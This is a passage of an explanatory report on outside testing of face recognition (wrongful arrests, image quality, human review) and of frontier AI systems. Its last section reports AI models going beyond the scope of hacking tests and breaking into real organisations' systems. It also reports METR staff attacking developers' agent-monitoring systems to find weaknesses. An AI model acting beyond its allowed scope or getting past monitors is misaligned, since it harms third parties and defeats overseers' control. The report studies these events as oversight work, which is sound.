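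That objection is technically fair, since the ACLU's result does not show how the software performs at 99%, but it is a weaker defence of how police used the product. *About-Face*, a timeline by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), notes that an earlier Amazon blog post about a police client had used a minimum of 85%. In early 2019 a news report revealed that a police department in Oregon applied no minimum, so the ACLU's setting was stricter than that department's. The department's system, which Amazon had helped to design, returned the five most similar faces however low they scored. An Amazon executive first defended the arrangement by saying that people reviewed every lead, and the company then went back to recommending 99%.

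### Searches with poor images

The ACLU searched with public photos of politicians, while police often have only a CCTV frame. Researchers outside the police rarely have such frames with a reliable record of who is in them, so they degrade clear photos by known amounts.

In *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025) tested ArcFace, an open-source algorithm, on synthetic faces. They generated 50,000 faces with an image model, used a second program to label each one by race and sex, and altered the contrast, brightness, blur, head angle or resolution in steps. In each of 256 runs, they drew a gallery of 167 faces that roughly matched the US population and searched it for 167 altered faces, 83 of them in the gallery and 84 not, using a fixed threshold.

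False positives were most common when images were close to their original quality and became less common as quality fell. Misses became more common, especially with blur and low resolution, and the highest miss rate was about 20 times the highest false positive rate. False positive rates tended to be highest for Black people, particularly Black women, but these differences shrank as quality fell. Differences in miss rates grew, and Asian and Black women had the highest rates.

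Several features of the design limit what these results say about police searches:

- The matching gallery photo was an unaltered version of the same image, so the test left out ageing and every other difference between two real photos of a person.
- The labels came from software that guesses race and sex, and the researchers assumed it made no mistakes. *Gender Shades* had found large errors in software of that kind.
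- A gallery of 167 faces offers few look-alikes.

Cuellar and colleagues also conclude that face recognition remains more accurate than many traditional forensic methods. They list a false positive rate of 0.0001% for face recognition on good images and 0.1% for fingerprint comparison. The first figure comes from a NIST report on 1:1 comparisons, so it understates the false positive rate of police searches of large galleries.

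*Impact of Blur and Resolution on Demographic Disparities in 1-to-Many Facial Identification* (2023) found that blur and low resolution increased false positives, apparently the opposite result. It also found a larger gap between men and women than between Black and white people. The threshold probably explains the disagreement over false positives. A blurred face gets a low similarity score against everyone, so a search with a fixed threshold returns nobody. If the system returns the most similar face regardless of score, blur makes a stranger more likely to rank first.

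*Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching* (Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues, 2026) shows how sharp this trade-off is. The researchers searched for 2,123 Black men in galleries of real mugshots, first with clear photos and then with copies shrunk to as little as 14 by 14 pixels. The table compares three ways of deciding whether a man is in a gallery of 12,926 people with two photos each.

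| Rule | Clear: listed men accepted | Clear: FPIR | 14 × 14: listed men accepted | 14 × 14: FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold set on clear photos | 99.8% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Threshold reset for each image quality | 99.8% | 0.2% | 64.4% | 34.9% |
| Ten algorithms must agree on the top face | 100% | 6.1% | 33.0% | 1.6% |

A threshold that works almost perfectly on clear photos makes the system nearly useless on very poor ones. Resetting it for poor photos restores many matches, but about a third of searches for men who aren't in the gallery then wrongly return a match. No police force could reset it perfectly, because that requires knowing in advance which of the people being searched for are in the gallery. Requiring ten algorithms to agree removes the need for a threshold and produces few false positives on poor photos, but it misses two-thirds of the men who are in the gallery.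 It also does worse than a threshold on clear photos.

These results are relevant to the British dispute over the national database, where a higher threshold cut the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%. At 18 by 18 pixels, the threshold set on clear photos rejected two-thirds of the listed men. Poor CCTV stills could therefore explain much of the British drop, even if many of the lost matches were correct. But the software was different, so the results show only that the forces' complaint is plausible.

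The experiment included only Black men, so it cannot measure a gap between groups. Pangelinan and colleagues say their earlier studies, including one from 2026, found false positive rates above 20% and substantial demographic differences when images were poor. They also report that the ten-algorithm rule had the smallest differences between groups in their previous tests. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) tests a different method, which checks how highly the top candidate's other stored photos rank, and reports similar accuracy across demographic groups. That method needs several photos of each person in the gallery.

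Real CCTV images usually have several faults at once. *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy* (2024) combined sunglasses, blur and low resolution and found a pronounced loss of accuracy. Digitally adding sunglasses to the gallery photos recovered up to 38% of the lost accuracy. Police galleries are also far larger than academic ones. The largest gallery that Pangelinan and colleagues used had about 13,000 people, roughly a thousandth of the number in NIST's largest tests. The false positive rates they measured could be much worse in a police-sized gallery, because larger galleries contain closer look-alikes, according to research reviewed in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026).

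### What outsiders cannot reach

Outsiders can test what companies sell to the public or release as open source. The products in *Gender Shades* and the re-audit were general services for software developers. British police bought their systems from NEC, Cognitec, Idemia and Corsight, and none of the tests in this section covered those companies. Amazon said Rekognition could not be downloaded for testing outside its own servers, so testing it through the public service was one of the few independent checks available at the time.

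Outsiders also cannot see how police set up a product. The ACLU had to assume a threshold and build its own gallery, and the public learned of the Oregon department's settings only from journalists. A result from a substitute gallery can show that a product is capable of serious errors, but not how many people the police have wrongly flagged.

Raji and Buolamwini warn that outside testers also face legal risk, because they may breach a company's terms of service or the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. Proposals to protect outside researchers of frontier models address the same problem. Raji and Buolamwini used the products as a paying developer would, which reduces the risk but limits the test to what such a customer can see.

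A company that dislikes the results can withdraw access. IBM removed face recognition from its public service in September 2019, and Kairos moved its services behind an expensive paywall after the re-audit, according to Raji and colleagues. This kept developers from using flawed products, but business customers may have kept using them after outsiders could no longer test them.

### The people in the test photos

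A fair test needs enough faces from every group, and collecting them can harm the people the test is meant to protect. Raji and colleagues took their celebrity photos from a collection that held 338,896 images of white people and 29,613 of Black people. They estimated that a Black person's image was twice as likely as a white person's to end up in the test. But by their counts, drawing equal numbers from each group would make it about 11 times as likely.

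The celebrities had not agreed to take part, and the researchers had no practical way to ask them. Letting people opt out would help only those who knew about the test, and each removal would change the test for the next product. IBM faced stronger objections when it responded to *Gender Shades* by building a more varied collection of Flickr photos, whose subjects had not agreed either. The National Physical Laboratory avoided this problem by recruiting volunteers, but that takes money and staff that most academics and campaigners lack.

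Balancing a test by race and sex can also leave other differences between the groups. The lighter-skinned women in the celebrity photos were 32 on average and the darker-skinned men 41, so a gap between those groups might partly reflect age. The test included few young people and hardly any children. Outcome tests also miss choices made during development. About three-quarters of the thousands of celebrities Clarifai's software could name were white, which an accuracy score on a balanced set of 80 celebrities would not show.

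Classifying everyone as male or female can harm transgender and non-binary people even when the software's makers consider the answer correct. An audit that pushes companies to classify more accurately may make the practice seem acceptable. Raji and colleagues argue that an audit should "expose blind spots rather than validate performance". In their view, an audit's results can justify stopping a deployment but not starting one.

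Publishing the test photos lets others check the work, but it also lets companies train on them, after which a good score means little. NIST keeps its photos secret for this reason. The Algorithmic Justice League no longer supplies the *Gender Shades* portraits because European data protection law now covers many of the faces, according to its *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*. It has released the products' original outputs instead, so researchers can recheck the calculations but cannot use the league's copy of the portraits to test a new product.

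Artificial faces like those in the experiment by Cuellar and colleagues can still raise the question of consent, even though they show no real people. The model that generated them was trained on 70,000 photos of real people, which its makers had also collected from Flickr.

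## Wrongful arrests and the human check on a match

Police and governments often respond to tests of the software by saying that a trained person reviews every match. Inspectors have found that staff sometimes skip this review, and wrongful arrests in the United States show that it can fail even when staff do it.

### The arrest of Robert Williams

In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Fifteen months later, police arrested Robert Williams for the theft, outside his home and in front of his wife and two young daughters. The ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit* calls it the first publicly reported wrongful arrest to result from a false face match. Williams's lawsuit made the police's records public, and *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (King, 2023) reconstructs the face recognition search. Williams's lawyers hired King, a biometrics researcher,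 but his account of events comes from those records and sworn testimony.

The shop's security contractor gave police three stills from its video. The thief wore a baseball cap, and his face was in shadow and at an angle to the camera. King estimates that the face measured about 43 by 44 pixels, with 17 to 20 pixels between the eyes. Vendors had told him that some software could handle about 35 pixels between the eyes if the photo was otherwise good. An image-quality filter could have stopped the search.

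Michigan State Police ran the search for Detroit in March 2019. Two algorithms, from Rank One Computing and NEC, searched about 49 million photos, including driving licences and arrest photos. Each algorithm always returned either 243 candidates or none, so a full list did not show that the thief was in the database. An expired licence photo of Williams came ninth on Rank One's list.

Three other results gave reason to doubt the match, though the first two are weak evidence. NEC's list did not include Williams, but its algorithm dated from about 2011 and probably could not handle such a poor image. A separate FBI search returned nobody, but the FBI's gallery may not have included Williams. Finally, Rank One's algorithm rated at least 243 other photos as more like the thief than Williams's current licence photo, which was also in the Michigan database.

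A state police analyst picked Williams from the list and noted several features that matched. The analyst also rated the image "poor" and recorded that eight features, including the ears, hairline, eyebrows and jaw, were hidden or obstructed. A supervisor approved the match four minutes after receiving it. Detroit's intelligence unit passed it to the detective without comparing the faces. The report carried a warning in bold that the match was only a lead.

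In July 2019 Detroit police showed a witness a photo lineup of Williams and several "fillers", people the police knew to be innocent. The witness, who worked for the security contractor and had seen the thief only on the same video, chose Williams. The detective then applied for an arrest warrant and, according to the ACLU, left out facts that would have warned the magistrate that the match and the lineup were unreliable.

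Police held Williams for 30 hours in January 2020. Three days after his release, the detective concluded that he was not the man in the video. The detective could have compared Williams with the man in the video before the arrest. KPBS (2020) reports that a prosecutor dropped the charges at a court hearing.

### The Detroit settlement

In June 2024 Detroit agreed to change its rules and to pay Williams $300,000 (CBS News, *Detroit will pay $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024) contains the terms, and almost every step of Williams's case would now violate one of them.

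| What happened to Williams | Detroit's rule since 2024 |
|---|---|
| Police ran a search over a shop theft | Searches only for serious violent crimes and first-degree home invasion |
| Staff searched with a poor image | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and report an image's flaws |
| His current photo was not among the candidates | The report must state how many other photos of the person the database holds, and their dates |
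| One analyst and a supervisor approved the match | Two examiners and a supervisor must sign |
| Police held a lineup because of the match | Police need independent evidence before a lineup |
| The witness had seen only the video | Only eyewitnesses may take part |
| The warrant relied on the match and the lineup | A warrant request needs further independent, reliable evidence |

The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) adds that a lineup may not use the photo the software found. Witnesses must see one photo at a time, so they cannot simply choose the closest likeness. The city also agreed to audit arrests and warrants that followed face searches between February 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. Detroit did not admit liability, but the court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

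The rule requiring independent evidence is probably the most valuable of these. A second examiner adds less, because both examiners look at the same two faces and the same resemblance can mislead both.

A federal judge in Kentucky has since reached a similar conclusion about arrests that rest on a match alone. In November 2026 he refused to dismiss a suit by Alain Vizcay Osorio, whom police in Florence had arrested over a fraudulent cheque. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports the judge's view that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The ruling came before any trial, so Osorio still has to prove his account. The ruling may also do little for people whom a witness picked from a lineup after the match, since police can present the lineup as corroboration.

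### The known cases

ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) put the number of known US cases at 15 in June 2026. The table lists seven of them, with details from court filings, press reports, and Yu and Wessler of the ACLU.

| Person | Police | How police confirmed the match | What did not fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | An officer compared the faces | He was miles from the crime |
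| Michael Oliver | Detroit | Lineup | He had tattoos covering his arms |
| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | Lineup | She was eight months pregnant |
| Kimberlee Williams | Three counties in Maryland | Officers compared the faces | She lived in Oklahoma and had never been to Maryland |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | Lineup | He lived more than 300 miles away |
| Trevis Williams | New York | A witness identification | He was eight inches taller than the suspect |
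| Jalil Richardson | Jacksonville, Florida | Lineup | His lawyer says he was at work hundreds of miles away |

Two of these people each spent six months in jail: Kimberlee Williams and Angela Lipps, a Tennessee grandmother arrested on behalf of police in Fargo, North Dakota. Lipps is suing for $10 million, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026).

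Dillon's case closely resembles Robert Williams's. ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) sets out his allegations, which no court has yet tested. A man had tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's, and an officer photographed the restaurant's surveillance footage on a computer screen. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face recognition search with those photos, or ones of similar quality, and reported a "93% match" to Dillon. The warrant application included that figure, although a similarity score is not the probability that a match is correct. After the search, the restaurant's manager chose Dillon from a lineup and wrote that she was 100% sure.

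She had also told police that the suspect was a regular customer, but Dillon lived 300 miles away. A search of number-plate cameras found no trace of his vehicles in the area. According to the complaint, the officer left all of this out of the application, along with a phone call in which Dillon denied being there and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Prosecutors later dropped the charge.

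Two more cases emerged in Jacksonville in 2026. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) says Richardson spent more than 50 days in jail, while Dillon's complaint says nearly three months. In September, Payne's *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (2026) described the arrest of a man she calls "Nick".

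In New York, a detective investigating a case of public lewdness sent surveillance video to the police department's main face recognition unit, which found no match. Within hours, a second unit, in the intelligence division, identified Trevis Williams as a possible match. Police held Williams for two days, and his case was eventually dismissed. The Legal Aid Society's *Violations of NYPD's Facial Recognition Policies* (2025) says it is unclear which photos the second unit searched or what it did differently. Each new search is another chance to match a look-alike, so a match after an earlier failure deserves more suspicion than a first match.

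### How many of those arrested were Black

None of these sources gives an exact count by race. When the ACLU knew of seven cases, it said nearly all involved Black people, and the ACLU of Michigan says all three people wrongly arrested in Detroit are Black. By spring 2026 the list had grown to 14, and Yu and Wessler said "most" were Black, which means at least eight. Richardson, the fifteenth, is also Black, according to the San Antonio Observer's *Florida Police Used AI to Jail A Black Man*, so the best current estimate is at least nine of 15.

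Nine of the 15 people wrongfully arrested (60%) were Black, compared with about 14% of the US population. This gap is consistent with the higher false match rates that NIST found for Black people, but that doesn't prove the software caused it. Police may search for Black suspects more often, Black people may be overrepresented in arrest photos, and officers may be quicker to arrest a Black suspect on weak evidence. Separating these causes would require data on the race of everyone police searched for and every candidate the software returned.

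### Why case reports cannot give a rate

A single well-documented case can prove that a safeguard can fail and show how it failed. The Detroit records prove that an analyst, a supervisor and a witness can all accept the same false match. They can't show how often this happens, because nobody reports the searches in which a reviewer correctly rejected every candidate.

The ACLU's count of 15 cases is a minimum. Adding Osorio and "Nick" would bring it to at least 17. Legal Aid, which represents New York defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, has seen seven wrongful arrests involving face recognition in five years, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report* (2026). Only one New York case is on the ACLU's list, so adding the other six would bring the total to about 23.

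Cases can also take years to surface. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in June 2021, and her case became public in April 2026. A bank's investigator had told police in two counties only that she had been "recognized", and police did not tell the court about the software. People whose cases become known often have unusually good evidence of innocence, such as a home in another state. Someone who matches the suspect's height, lives near the crime and was alone that evening may find it much harder to clear their name.

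Judging the human check requires knowing how many false candidates reviewers saw and how many of those they accepted. Dividing Legal Aid's seven cases by the roughly 26,000 searches in the New York inspector general's report gives one wrongful arrest in about 3,700 searches, but this is a poor substitute. The two figures may cover different years, Legal Aid sees only its own clients, and most searches don't lead to an arrest.

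### How well people compare unfamiliar faces

Researchers can measure such a rate in experiments because they know who is in each photo. White, Kemp and colleagues (*Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, 2014) asked Australian passport staff to compare photos with people standing in front of them. The officers accepted 14% of the photos that showed somebody else. On other tests they did no better than students or the general public. Some officers were very accurate, but accuracy was unrelated to time in the job, so a force may gain more by selecting reviewers for ability than by relying on experience.

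Reviewing the results of a search is harder. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (2015), White, Dunn and colleagues gave people a face and a list of similar-looking candidates that software had found in a large passport database. Participants had to pick the matching candidate or decide that none matched. Students made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better. Specialist facial examiners, who have much more training, were 20 percentage points more accurate than both groups.

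The specialists were still wrong about three times in ten. Dillon's complaint gives the same figure for professional examiners without naming a source; the figure may come from this experiment. The specialists' errors include missing the right person as well as choosing the wrong one, so their error rate overstates how often a reviewer would accuse an innocent person.

The best evidence for the police's position is *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms* (Phillips, Yates and colleagues, 2018). In the study, 57 forensic facial examiners and several other groups looked at 20 difficult pairs of photos and rated how sure they were that each pair showed the same person. The score below is the chance that a participant rates a randomly chosen matching pair higher than a randomly chosen non-matching pair, so guessing gives 0.5.

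| Group | Median score |
|---|---|
| Facial examiners | 0.93 |
| Facial reviewers, with less training | 0.87 |
| People with a natural talent for faces | 0.83 |
| Fingerprint examiners | 0.76 |
| Students | 0.68 |

The best algorithm scored 0.96, and averaging its ratings with one examiner's worked better than averaging two examiners' ratings. So a skilled person can improve on the software. But the examiners had months to complete the test, while the supervisor in Detroit took four minutes. The examiners also judged the faces without knowing the algorithm's ratings, whereas a police reviewer sees a face only because the software has already selected it.

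Seeing the software's answer changes how people judge whether two faces match. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (2020), Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin of the Maryland Test Facility showed 376 volunteers pairs of faces. Some volunteers first saw a label with a judgment of "same person" or "different people", attributed to either a computer or another human. The label shifted volunteers' own ratings by a full step on the scale, whichever source they thought it came from.

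The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling a pair a match, but not how well they could tell matching pairs from pairs of different people. A reviewer who sees the label "match" will therefore accept more correct matches and more false ones. The volunteers were not professional examiners, who may resist the effect better.

People are also worse at recognising faces of another race. Meissner and Brigham (2001) pooled 39 papers on memory for faces, with nearly 5,000 participants, in *Thirty years of investigating the own-race bias in memory for faces*. Participants were 1.56 times as likely to falsely recognise a stranger of another race as one of their own. This applies directly to witnesses at a lineup, who rely on memory. A reviewer compares two photos side by side, but Megreya, White and Burton (2011) found the same weakness in that task when they tested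 British and Egyptian viewers in *The other-race effect does not rely on memory*. If most reviewers in a force are white, the human check may therefore catch fewer mistakes about Black suspects, for whom many algorithms already produce more false matches.

### Why people repeat the software's mistakes

The chance that a search ends in a wrong identification is

P(software returns a stranger) × P(reviewer accepts the stranger, given that the software returned them)

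A police force that tests its reviewers on random pairs of strangers will underestimate the second term, because the software returns the strangers who look most like the suspect. Robert Williams's photo ranked ninth out of 49 million, so by the algorithm's measure only about one photo in five million looked as much like the thief. The analyst then chose him from 243 candidates, which selected for resemblance a second time. In a larger gallery, the closest stranger is likely to look more like the suspect and be harder for a reviewer to reject.

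Field trials also suggest that human reviewers miss many errors. In the University of Essex study of the Metropolitan Police's early trials, operators rejected 16 alerts and let through at least 14 false ones. If all 16 rejections were correct, the operators caught only about half of the known false alerts. A check that halves the number of errors is worth having, but it is much weaker than people would expect if they were told that a trained person reviews every match.

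A lineup has the same weakness. The software picks a suspect who resembles the culprit, and police then choose fillers who resemble the suspect. An innocent suspect will therefore usually look more like the culprit than any filler does. Phil Mayor, one of Robert Williams's lawyers, described this as using "a computer to create a rigged lineup", according to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

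A witness's pick is much weaker evidence when an innocent suspect would closely resemble the culprit. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a witness picks a guilty suspect 60% of the time, and picks an innocent one 10% of the time if the suspect looks no more like the culprit than the fillers do. A pick then multiplies the odds of guilt by six. If the innocent suspect is a close look-alike whom the witness would pick 50% of the time, a pick multiplies the odds by only 1.2. If the match had a 50% chance of being right before the lineup, a pick would raise that chance to 86% in the first case and about 55% in the second. According to Dillon's complaint, witnesses wrongly picked the software's candidate in more than half of the 15 known cases.

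Facts that had little to do with their faces could have cleared these people. Trevis Williams was too tall, Woodruff was visibly pregnant, and Dillon lived at the other end of Florida. A look-alike is no more likely than anyone else to have been near the crime, so evidence of where a person was can expose an error that comparing the photos again would repeat. Jacksonville Beach's written policy already required officers to treat a match only as a lead but, according to the complaint, did not specify what other evidence they needed before asking for a warrant.

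## Who evaluates frontier AI systems from outside, and with what access

A few government institutes and private groups test frontier AI systems from outside the companies that build them. They check whether a model could help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon. They also look for misalignment, where a model acts against its developer's intentions, and test whether the developer's safeguards would catch it. Much of the published work concerns the American developers Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

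Nearly all of these evaluators need the developer's consent, whereas the federal auditors who reviewed airport face recognition have a legal right to an agency's records. How far to trust an evaluation therefore depends on who chose the questions, what the evaluators could see, who paid and who could stop publication.

### The government institutes

The British government set up the AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023 and funds it. AISI describes itself as the largest government team working on AI safety and security, and it has studied more than 30 frontier systems. Its staff choose what to test, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological risks. Developers voluntarily let them examine models before and after release, and could stop doing so.

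AISI can test versions of a model that ordinary customers never get. In one evaluation it used Claude Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic builds into its general-release models, so the test could measure the model's abilities and not just what the filters blocked. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test and affected real people and organisations.

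AISI published its own account of the incident on 4 August 2026 and no longer turns on internet access by default. Nine in 43 is about 21%, but that rate doesn't indicate how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use, because the task was hacking and the safeguards were off.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, the laboratory that runs the main face recognition tests. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025. In August 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. The federal government funds it, and its staff design their own tests, but these agreements are voluntary too.

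CAISI does not need a developer's agreement to test a model that anyone can download. In autumn 2025 it published a critical evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had no say in the questions or the report. The centre therefore has the most freedom to test models that are already public, whose release can no longer be prevented.

### METR and the private evaluators

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit, has published more work on these questions than any other private evaluator. It studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves. METR is funded by donations, some of them from AISI, and has a small contract with the European AI Office. It takes no money from AI companies and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses a large amount of free model access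 that it would otherwise have to buy. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026.

METR's access varies by project. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models for a pilot study, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Evaluators could also read the models' raw chains of thought, the text a model writes while it works through a problem.

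In other projects METR tries to defeat the monitoring systems that developers use to watch their own AI agents for misbehaviour. In March 2026 it reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's monitoring systems and had found several new weaknesses. In October it reported a similar exercise at OpenAI, in which a METR employee worked with someone from Redwood Research, another AI safety group. These results are among the easiest to interpret, since a tester either gets past the monitor or does not. Failing to get past it would prove much less than succeeding, because three weeks is a short time.

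On 15 October 2026 Anthropic widened METR's access. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic calls this access "employee-like" and promises that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. According to a Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), the METR team has six people, who get company hardware, office space and nearly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk team. The report adds that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis. Anthropic and other companies have also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

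Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Other firms, such as Irregular, build tests that developers then run. According to IT Brief New Zealand, Claude models broke into real organisations' systems in four incidents during cybersecurity tests built by Irregular. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

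Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives an unplanned example of how outside review can help. The company first found three incidents in a search of about 141,000 test transcripts. Only while assembling material to share with METR did it notice that it had missed some transcripts, which included a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

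The table compares the terms of several of these arrangements.

| Evaluator | Who sets the questions | Access | Who pays | Who controls publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | AISI | Models before and after release, some without safeguards | UK government | AISI writes its own reports |
| CAISI | CAISI | Unreleased models by agreement, downloadable ones freely | US government | CAISI writes its own reports; agreements cover unreleased models |
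| METR, October 2026 review | METR, within the claims in Anthropic's report | The internal risk report only | METR's donors | Anthropic could veto or redact |
| METR, November 2026 assessment | METR, on a subject agreed with Anthropic | Staff interviews and internal data | METR's donors, with free model use from Anthropic | Anthropic could redact; METR could disclose that it had |
| Irregular | Irregular, for Anthropic | Models without the usual cyber safeguards | Presumably Anthropic | Presumably set by contract |

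### METR's October review of Anthropic's risk report

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment. METR's reviewers read the internal version, which included material Anthropic had withheld from the public, and gave their verdict in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

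Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples they had seen that were missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

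The verdict rested mainly on the model's inability to cause a catastrophe. Such a model is safe whatever it is inclined to do, but that protection shrinks with each more capable model. A verdict based mainly on good safeguards might have held for the next model too.

Jurkovic and colleagues called their review "relatively lightweight" because they worked only from the report. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but they could not check the evidence. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR made only small changes after hearing the company's comments. Although Anthropic did not block this critical review, a veto can still distort the public record, because readers might not learn of a review that a company had blocked.

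An earlier review by METR seems to have led Anthropic to change its February report. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk of models automating AI research. METR then updated its review to reflect the corrections Anthropic planned to make, and said it expected the public report to be revised accordingly.

### The November assessment and the missing evidence

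METR's next assessment was much more thorough. It examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, which matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may have less time to notice and fix problems. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use.

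METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up near 1.3 or 3 times. Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other choices of analysis gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up.

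Outsiders can examine the index but not most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it did so to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether the findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

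Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If competitors could learn from the evidence how to speed up their own research, publishing it could increase the risk that METR was there to assess. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding material that was merely embarrassing or commercially useful, and readers have to trust METR to tell the difference. They also have to trust METR's interpretation, though METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain how to put it together. A second team might have interpreted the same evidence differently, but outsiders can't check because they can't see it.

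The assessment also showed that what Anthropic told the public differed from what it told METR. The public risk report described the speed-up as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said a figure above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report.

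The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, but a factor of two mattered to Anthropic's safety policy. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Five days later, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests that METR's review may have had some influence, though Anthropic gave a different basis for the decision.

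### Whether METR is independent enough

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators and compared them to the supervisors that banking regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) responds in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too close to Anthropic and has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

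The objection about authority is the hardest to answer. A bank supervisor acts for a government that can penalise the bank, while METR can only publish, and partly on terms that Anthropic sets. The staffing objection is also strong, because two and a half people for 11 weeks is about 28 weeks of one person's work, which is very little for studying how a large company does its research.

The evidence on whether social ties compromise evaluators is more mixed. METR's ties to Anthropic have not stopped it from criticising the company. It publicly called Anthropic's August risk report far from adequate for ruling out misalignment, and thought it plausible that the models the report covered had already crossed a warning threshold. The ties could still affect what METR's staff choose to investigate or how much benefit of the doubt they give. An evaluator without such ties could repeat part of the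 work, but people with the expertise often come from the same small community.

Confidentiality also complicates outside evaluation. Developers have a reason to be careful about what they share, since each evaluator they admit is another place from which secrets could leak. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of secrecy, and at the strictest end only researchers directly involved in a project know which developer's model they are testing. Attackers have targeted METR, stealing a key to public models in one incident and probing its systems in another, but METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

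Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) in a personal capacity. She argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make standard claims that an auditor could check, and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. A good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. She therefore wants the underlying evidence to be public, so that other researchers can dispute the conclusions and develop better methods. On that view, the redactions in November damaged the credibility of one assessment and also removed material the field could have learned from.

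### The dismissals at OpenAI

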